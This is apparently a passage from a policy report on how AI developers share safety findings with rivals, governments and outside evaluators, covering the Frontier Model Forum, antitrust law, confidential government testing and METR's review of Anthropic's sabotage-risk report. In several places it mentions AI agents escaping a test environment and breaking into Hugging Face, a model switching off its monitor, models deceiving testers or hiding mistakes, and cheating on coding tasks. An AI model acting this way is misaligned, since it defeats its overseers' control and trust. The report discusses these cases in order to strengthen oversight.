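The policy leaves a lot to Transluce's judgement, and any nondisclosure agreement Transluce has signed in exchange for special access overrides it. That is probably unavoidable in a first attempt. The policy's main advantage over one copied from software is that Transluce considers who could act on the information, instead of assuming the developer can.

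### The AI-ISAC that has yet to open

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to circulate information about threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models.

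In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private association had already used the same name when it announced its own AI-ISAC at Kennedy Space Center in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

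Some people in the industry doubt that a new body is necessary. The ISAC for information technology companies responded to the plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. That ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the record of AIS partly supports its view, since a new channel attracts few contributors unless someone works hard to recruit them. Banks and hospitals also need to hear about AI-powered attacks, and they already belong to their own ISACs.

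CISA would be a natural organiser, but its position has weakened. Daniel says it now issues fewer alerts because of cuts to its staff and funding. The White House has since set up an AI task force to deal with some of the same risks. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concern that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without the agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that instead urged the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge.

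The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026). It also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but adopted no rules. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's approach relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the 2015 Act makes possible. If the Act lapses again, the AI-ISAC would have to recruit members without the Act's protections.

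Even an active AI-ISAC would mostly share news of attacks, because that is its purpose under the plan and what the Act covers. A developer that discovered its model deceiving testers would have to share the finding elsewhere, such as through the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest developers fund.

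## How do rival AI developers share sensitive findings?

Six large American companies exchange safety and security findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement on what they could share with each other. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

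During that year, the Forum practised sharing less secret material. Anthropic had published several ways of jailbreaking models (getting past their safeguards), and OpenAI had published reports on malicious users. The Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about both, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

### What the 2025 agreement covers

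Only members take part, and whatever they share must relate to one of three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, or training data that someone has tampered with |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Who the attackers may be, how they get in, technical signs of an attack |
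| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

A discovery that a model deceives its testers would probably count as a vulnerability, because the deception undermines the model's intended function. A general method for training honest models is harder to classify, because the Forum doesn't list safety methods as a separate category. A company could still offer the method as the remedy for a known flaw.

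The companies also accept limits on how they use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company may use the information to improve its defences, design tests, fix weaknesses in its own systems or do safety research. It may also generate artificial training examples from it to close a known safety gap. These limits are practical for a jailbreak, which has few other uses, but less so for a training technique.

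The companies have not published the agreement. Outsiders therefore don't know how quickly a member should pass on a serious flaw, whether it can stay anonymous, or what happens to a recipient that misuses the information. The word "voluntary" suggests but doesn't confirm that a company may withhold any finding.

### What members have shared so far

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared information in all three categories by February 2026, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the arrangement to develop datasets for testing models and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. In May it said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

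The Forum did not say in either announcement how many items members had exchanged, or describe any flaw that one company found and another then fixed. Government auditors were able to show that nearly all early participants in the US cybersecurity feed received warnings without supplying any, but nobody outside the Forum can check whether its members do the same.

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that channels for frontier AI risks should prioritize useful signals over volume. This is reasonable, given the complaints about the government feed. But the Forum could still describe an old jailbreak once the details were no longer dangerous, including who fixed it and how long that took.

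### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it. Suppose a developer finds that its new model switched off a monitoring program during an internal test.

Information sharing means telling other developers about a problem so that they can check their own models. Companies continuously share information with one another. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body, usually because a law requires it within a set time for events above a certain threshold. Incident response means stopping the model, finding the cause and repairing any damage.

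The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting to regulators, because companies will share less if warning a competitor also creates a duty to report. It recommends defining reportable incidents precisely and leaving near misses to voluntary sharing. This is a sensible way to get candid warnings, though it also suits companies that would rather not deal with regulators. In slides for a government workshop two days later, the Forum stated that it was not involved in mandatory reporting. Six competitors could therefore know about a near miss that no regulator hears about.

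### Why some findings are easier to share than others

A developer probably gives up less by sharing a jailbreak than by sharing any other kind of finding. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so the developer that finds one can protect its own model and then warn the others without revealing how it trains. It can expect similar warnings in return, and it lowers the chance of a disaster at another company that would bring stricter rules for everyone.

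Sharing a safety method with a rival can also reveal how a company trains its models. Suppose a company has found a way to stop its models from cheating on programming tasks. To let a rival reproduce the result, it may have to explain what data it used, how it scored the model's answers and when in training it intervened. The rival's engineers would then learn how the company makes its models good at programming, as well as how to make a model more honest.

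Developers can avoid revealing their training methods by sharing a finished tool instead. For example, a company can use a dataset of dangerous prompts, like those the Forum has developed, to test its own model without learning how others trained theirs. But a test only helps the company find a problem. If the fix requires a change to training, someone still has to explain that change.

Sharing a capability finding with rivals can speed up the race between developers. If a company tells its rivals that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, they get time to prepare for their own models gaining that ability. They also learn that the ability is within reach and roughly how far ahead the company is, so they may hurry to catch up. The company could wait to warn them until it announces the model, but the warning would then be less useful. Capability findings fall within the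 Forum's third category, but the Forum has not said whether members share them before release.

### Testing a rival's model

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for made-up facts. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

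This approach avoids some of the difficulty of sharing methods, because a company can give a rival the results of a test without sharing the test itself. It can also expose blind spots, since a company tends to test for the problems it already worries about.

However, Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies in this exercise tested only models they had already released, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. The companies would learn more that outsiders can't find out if they tested each other's models before launch, when the developer still has time to fix a flaw or delay the release. However, this would require them to show a competitor their next product.

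### A shared interest in stopping copies

The companies' interests align more closely when someone is copying models from all of them. Distillation, training one model on another's answers, has many legitimate uses, but American companies object when competitors distill their models on an industrial scale, in violation of their terms of service. The copy gains many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the weights, people can run the model where no company can monitor its use.

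In April 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect model copying by Chinese competitors (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026).

Sharing helps because each company sees only part of the activity. Someone trying to copy a model can spread questions across many accounts at several companies so that no single account looks suspicious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists clues that the think tank CNAS has suggested exchanging, including account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour, and coded versions of prompts. Companies can match the coded prompts without reading each other's customers' messages.

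Sharing these clues reveals little about how a company trains its models, and the companies have a strong commercial motive to share them because they all gain if the copier fails. Their cooperation here is therefore weak evidence that they would tell each other about an embarrassing flaw.

Even with this motive, the companies have been cautious. Just Security quotes Meserole telling Congress that antitrust concerns had made members wary of even discussing how to detect the copying, and that they had not yet discussed how to stop it. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which was about detection. Meserole also said that copying had helped cut the lead of American models over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

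### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court would probably treat an exchange of jailbreaks this way, and the companies would have a good case.

A conversation about a flaw can easily turn to the model that has it, what else that model can do and when it will launch. Rivals who know each other's plans may compete less. ProMarket notes that the Justice Department regards an exchange of information as a possible antitrust violation even without explicit price-fixing. It also warns that companies in a private circle can gain an advantage over those outside. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not in the Forum, for example, so they may learn of a jailbreak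 only when someone uses it on their models.

An intermediary may reduce the antitrust risk when rival developers share findings. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that developers who share technical safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a government or private body to do it for them. Such a body can settle in advance what members may discuss, remove prices and product plans from what they send, and keep a record to show a regulator. But it can't make an unlawful exchange lawful, so competitors who share prices through a trade association can still break the law.

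A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model may want to call a counterpart there right away. According to Just Security, the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to allow such calls without a review. A company can ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a proposed collaboration, but the answer often takes months.

Officials have done little to reassure developers about antitrust law. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum, but Just Security found that by August they had issued no guidance on AI security. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said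 he wanted to make sure companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

Antitrust is also a convenient explanation, since it sounds better than admitting that a company doesn't want to help a competitor. Just Security accepts that rivalry plays a part but considers antitrust fears a central obstacle. It relies on public appeals from the companies and off-the-record remarks by their employees, which would be much the same if antitrust fears were only part of the reason companies don't share.

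### Sharing findings and slowing down together

In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a remedy in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Under the bill, companies sued by a rival or customer for cooperating could defend themselves by proving that they had acted in good faith and only to address certain risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off. The bill might therefore cover a discovery that models hide mistakes from their supervisors, which the 2015 cybersecurity law probably doesn't cover.

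Companies would have to adopt controls limiting other uses of what they received. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks. A Just Security article describes abuse as highly unlikely with these safeguards, but its writers are not neutral, since they work with an institute that advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay a model, if they notify the Justice Department first. This is much more contentious than sharing findings, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product resembles the kind of restriction that courts automatically treat as illegal. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says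 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the FTC doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption so they could agree on limits. The administration later dismissed their request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about coordinated slowdowns for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

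These objections hardly apply to warning a competitor about a jailbreak. Officials could confirm that companies may exchange safety findings without deciding whether they may slow down together. Putting both questions in one bill could delay the easier reform. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one point in 2026.

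### How companies scored on sharing

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic outside assessment of information sharing, but it covers the period before the Forum's agreement. It examines eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including one to share information about AI risks with each other and with governments. The paper divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores every company on each.

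The study used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. Four of the indicators concern information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
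| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Belongs to one that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |

The perfect score is weak evidence that companies share information about risks. Every company earned it by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and Wang and colleagues weren't sure that members shared such information there. Seven companies met the last indicator, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

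Forum members also averaged higher across all 30 indicators, at 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other companies. This doesn't show that the Forum improved their behaviour, because its members build some of the most capable models and may have been under more pressure to publish safety documents.

The method would also give no credit to a company that regularly warned its rivals but never said so publicly, yet it could give a point to a company that joined a consortium and told the other members nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may keep their promises without publishing evidence. They recommend that future commitments require each company to report publicly on what it did, for example after six months. The Forum's members could publish such a report without revealing any of the flaws they had shared.

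### When the alternative is silence

The main argument for private exchange is that a company might otherwise not share a finding at all. Its lawyers and publicity staff might refuse to let it publish evidence that a model deceives users, but agree to let it tell five other companies in confidence. Some material is also too dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that still works. The Forum plans to distribute tools too sensitive to release publicly, and to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members.

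Private exchange could also replace publication, because a company that would once have published a worrying result might decide that telling the Forum was enough. No public evidence shows whether companies more often share findings they would otherwise have published or findings they would have kept to themselves. The companies could supply some by recording whether they had considered publishing each finding they shared.

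Members would probably also find the rules on use hard to enforce. Once a company's engineers understand a rival's finding, they can't unlearn it, and the rival would struggle to prove that a later improvement came from it. Withholding is even harder to detect than misuse, because other members don't know the finding exists. A company could share dozens of minor jailbreaks, keep quiet about its most serious problem, and still look like a generous contributor.

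Three of the members may set up a body with more authority. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes plans for a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. The brokers' organisation can fine or expel its members, and a government agency supervises it. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch theirs by early 2027 without government oversight, so they would have to police themselves.

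## How do AI developers share findings with governments in confidence?

Developers pass information to governments through voluntary testing agreements, reports required by law and informal briefings. Unlike a rival developer, a government can respond to a safety finding by testing a model against classified knowledge of weapons or hacking, warning hospitals and power companies, or forcing a company to withdraw its product.

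| Route | What the government receives | When | Who sees it | What protects it from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Access to the model itself | Before and after release | The agency's testers | The terms of the agreement, and exemptions from public-records law |
| Legal filing | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | By deadlines in the law | A named office, and any officials it may pass them to | The law that requires the filing |
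| Informal briefing | Whatever the company chooses to mention | At any time | The people in the conversation | Trust, and the lack of a written record |

### Voluntary testing agreements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models with the developer's consent. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

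Access to a model is more useful to a government than a written summary, because officials can run their own tests and may find a problem the company missed. It also reveals less about how the company trains its models than an explanation of its methods would.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Because the agreements are voluntary, the testing agency also can't require a company to show it a model.

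In the United States, anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers confidential commercial information, which probably includes most of what a developer tells a testing agency about an unreleased product.

### Reports required by law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

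Other parts of SB 53 require developers to report to the government in confidence. As signed, the law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The public can't obtain these reports through California's public-records law, but from 2027 the office is supposed to publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

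New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives large developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They must also send it a report on the risks of each of their most capable models, normally by the time the model reaches the market, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these documents, and the public may get only a summary.

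These laws mainly require plans, risk assessments and accident reports. A developer that discovers a better way to detect a deceptive model may not have to report it if no accident has occurred.

### Informal briefings

A company's head of safety can also telephone an official. At the CSET workshop on automated AI research, some participants with government experience spoke well of this kind of informal sharing. An informal warning can reach officials while a company is still unsure what it has found, long before it knows enough to complete an incident form.

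Informal briefings also have weaknesses. The company chooses what to mention and whom to tell, and the only official who remembers the conversation may change jobs. If the company sends slides or a long email, the agency has a record that somebody could request under FOIA. This gives both sides a reason to share the most sensitive parts only orally, which makes it harder to check later what the government knew.

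### Early access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that added a new arrangement to the agreements with NIST.

A developer training a model that is unusually good at finding holes in software can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

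The order says access should come with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the details to a framework that officials had to design within 60 days. It also says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Companies had some influence over the terms. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

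The classified test covers only hacking. If the developer discovers that its model hides mistakes from its supervisors, the order gives no obvious place to report this, though the developer could still tell CAISI. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy, from making AI behave as people intend towards protecting against security threats such as cyberattacks.

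The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports of flaws from many industries and decides which are most urgent. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of the non-profit's lawsuit for the government's records, says that the White House has not disclosed which companies take part or on what terms.

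### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models worldwide, giving the company ninety minutes to comply. At first, only organisations the government had approved regained access to one of the models, Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

That same month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations at first. The public learned of this through leaks, which OpenAI then confirmed. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

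The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) also describes it as licensing in practice. The action against Anthropic relied on a different power, and no public document ties it to the framework. But any developer considering whether to opt out knows how quickly the government can take a model off the market.

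### The lawsuit over the framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An unnamed official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

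Protect Democracy asked for the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's page on the case, lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

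The government soon released 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy but had blacked out nearly all of them. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy from Protect Democracy, could learn little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the conversation (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

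In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the two programmes. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

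The refusal came with an index that briefly describes each record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privilege for internal deliberation and advice |
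| Draft of the executive order, 24 May | 7 | The same privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

The index therefore revealed a few facts that the White House had refused to give in August, such as the framework's title and length. Nothing in it is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The government pointed to the draft order for the legal authority behind both programmes, but it is withholding that order too. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

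### The government's reasons and the critics'

In its letter, the government says releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says the lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which companies gave the Office of the National Cyber Director for national security purposes.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A list of the organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone trying to steal it. A developer that knew the exact score at which a model becomes "covered" could train its model to fall just short. Companies would stop giving agencies their customer lists if those lists then became public.

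None of this justifies withholding every page. Protect Democracy says it wants only the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the participants' names and the process for deciding who gets access, not the classified tests or thresholds. The names are the hardest to publish safely, but a rule about how a company applies for review or challenges a decision would be of almost no use to a thief. The government answered that it could not usefully separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

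The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. The remark may have been careless, or somebody may have classified the framework later. The privilege claim has a weakness too, because the privilege is meant for communications within the government, and Protect Democracy says that officials have shown the framework to selected AI companies. A judge would have to see the documents to settle either point.

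Protect Democracy argues that secrecy prevents the usual checks on government from working. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and a company left off the list of trusted partners can't find out why. The organisation also fears favouritism towards particular companies or countries. Allen points to the administration's past conflicts with AI companies as a reason not to assume it will act in good faith, but agrees that the most capable models should undergo rigorous safety tests.

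Tom Chavez, who starts and invests in technology companies, said in a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) that in more than 25 years he had never had to make decisions in an industry whose federal rules outsiders could not read.

The secrecy also affects safety research. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Outside evaluators and companies are now working on ways to prevent a repeat, but Protect Democracy notes that they can't know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure or whether its requirements conflict with the safeguards they are building.

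Another criticism is that nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes. The NSA's director sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already work with the agencies involved and have secure buildings, so the tests could stay classified. They don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they do depend on government funding, so they are better placed to find a technical error than to challenge a policy.

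Navaie wants a public log of every restriction. The government's index partly serves that purpose, but the public got it only because somebody sued, and the published descriptions include no date for reconsidering the refusal.

### Testing in Washington before London

When the US institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said it planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its UK counterpart. But in September 2026, the US government asked developers to let US agencies test new models before the UK institute saw them.

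The request fits the wording of the June order, which offers the government access before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". If those partners include foreign institutes, Britain has to wait until the US government has had access. Protect Democracy reads the order as giving the US government exclusive access for that period. But without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether the government only prefers to go first or whether the rules ever forbid sharing with another country. Conner lists this among the open questions.

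The US government has a plausible reason for wanting to test first. If a model can break into military networks, US officials would want to know before anyone abroad, even an ally, can use it. The developer mostly loses time. If it plans to release a model in five weeks and US agencies take 30 days, the British testers have only a few days left, and the developer has even less time to fix anything they find. The developer could delay the release, but its competitors might not delay theirs.

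Testing second would matter less for the British if US testers shared what they had learned. But the US tests are classified, and the order mentions sharing the assessments with developers and researchers, not with other governments. British testers might therefore spend their few days repeating US work instead of looking for something new.

The episode shows that an alliance does not determine who sees sensitive AI findings, or in what order. Each government wants early access, and the developer has to keep both satisfied. A developer based in the United States has good reason to satisfy the US government first, because that government can stop its sales with an export order.

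### What companies promise on paper

Some companies' safety frameworks include plans for sharing information with governments. In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria based on practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a framework commits the company to sharing information with other developers and with governments. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

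| Company | Score on sharing | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Promises to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protections than its standard ones, and to tell AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum about dangerous weapons-related abilities |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Promises threat intelligence to industry partners and more detailed information to its own government |
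| Amazon | 75% | Describes how it shares threats with other developers and government agencies |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | Lists what it would share, but is vague about who would receive it |
| OpenAI | 10% | Mentions working with government, but not what it would share |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. These companies typically wrote in their frameworks that the company "may" or "aims to" share information, or they treated outsiders as advisers rather than recipients of findings.

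Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks said, and they warn that the documents may overstate or understate what companies do in practice. This limits what OpenAI's score can show, because the company had an agreement giving NIST access to its major new models before release, a more substantial form of sharing than most of the promises in the table. Anthropic released a new version of its framework while they were writing, so its score may already be out of date.

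The scores are more useful for tracking whether a company is loosening its promises. In February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August its framework said only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for changes like this. A company might still report every emergency under the weaker wording, but failing to do so would no longer break its promise.

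The two highest-scoring companies both favor their home governments. Anthropic promises to notify the US government, and G42 reserves its more detailed information for the government of the United Arab Emirates. If other developers do the same, a company's home government will often learn of a finding before the governments of the countries where most of the company's users live.

### Does confidentiality make companies more candid?

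The usual argument for confidentiality is that a company will admit a problem to an official if the admission stays private. A published report can scare customers, help competitors and end up as evidence in a lawsuit. Toner and colleagues warn about strict disclosure laws for the same reason.

The evidence for this argument is mostly testimony from people who have taken part in such exchanges, and they can't know what companies left out. The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack is evidence against the argument. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that explained why its safeguards had failed, and two outside evaluators it had invited published their own analysis on the same day. This is a special case, because another company was the victim and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. Still, it shows that a developer under enough public pressure can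 be quite open about an embarrassing failure.

Confidentiality also protects a company only from the public, and a developer may worry more about what the government will do with the information. If a voluntary test shows that a model is alarmingly good at hacking, officials could respond with an export order like the one Anthropic received. The June order calls for limits on how the government uses its access, but because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether those limits rule out such a response. A public promise not to punish honest reports might encourage candour more than a private promise to keep them confidential. The public promise would need exceptions, since a government can't ignore a model that is about to cause serious harm.

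The Congressional Research Service adds that taking part may expose companies to more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. Officials need those answers, but a cautious company could respond by writing less down. Storing so many sensitive details in federal systems would also attract hackers.

Governments can reduce the harm to public oversight without exposing companies' secrets. An agency could keep every finding confidential and still publish the programme's rules, how many models it tested, and how often developers changed something as a result. California's annual summary of incidents should give the public some of this information. The summary will be useful only if enough companies report that the state can describe incidents without revealing which companies were involved.

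GOLD EAGLE relies on the legal protections in the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has recently renewed only for short periods. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official said at the launch that without renewal the project would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore has to decide whether to keep the project going, although the administration has published neither its terms nor a list of its members.

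## What can outside evaluators publish about evidence they saw in confidence?

A developer that doesn't want to publish its safety evidence can show it to an independent evaluator, either instead of a government or in addition to one. The evaluator reads the material in confidence and publishes its conclusions. The developer usually has the right to redact passages from the evaluator's text before publication. The public gets an outsider's opinion of the evidence and sees some of it.

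METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published a series of reviews based on evidence it saw in confidence. It has for years tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but developers give it free use of their models.

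### The 2025 pilot

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. The team received both the full draft and the version Anthropic planned to publish, with the proposed cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what followed.

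METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted the company to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken the abilities the company's safety rules cover. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. To test the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview in time and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

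METR's questioning caught a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had to take other answers on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model.

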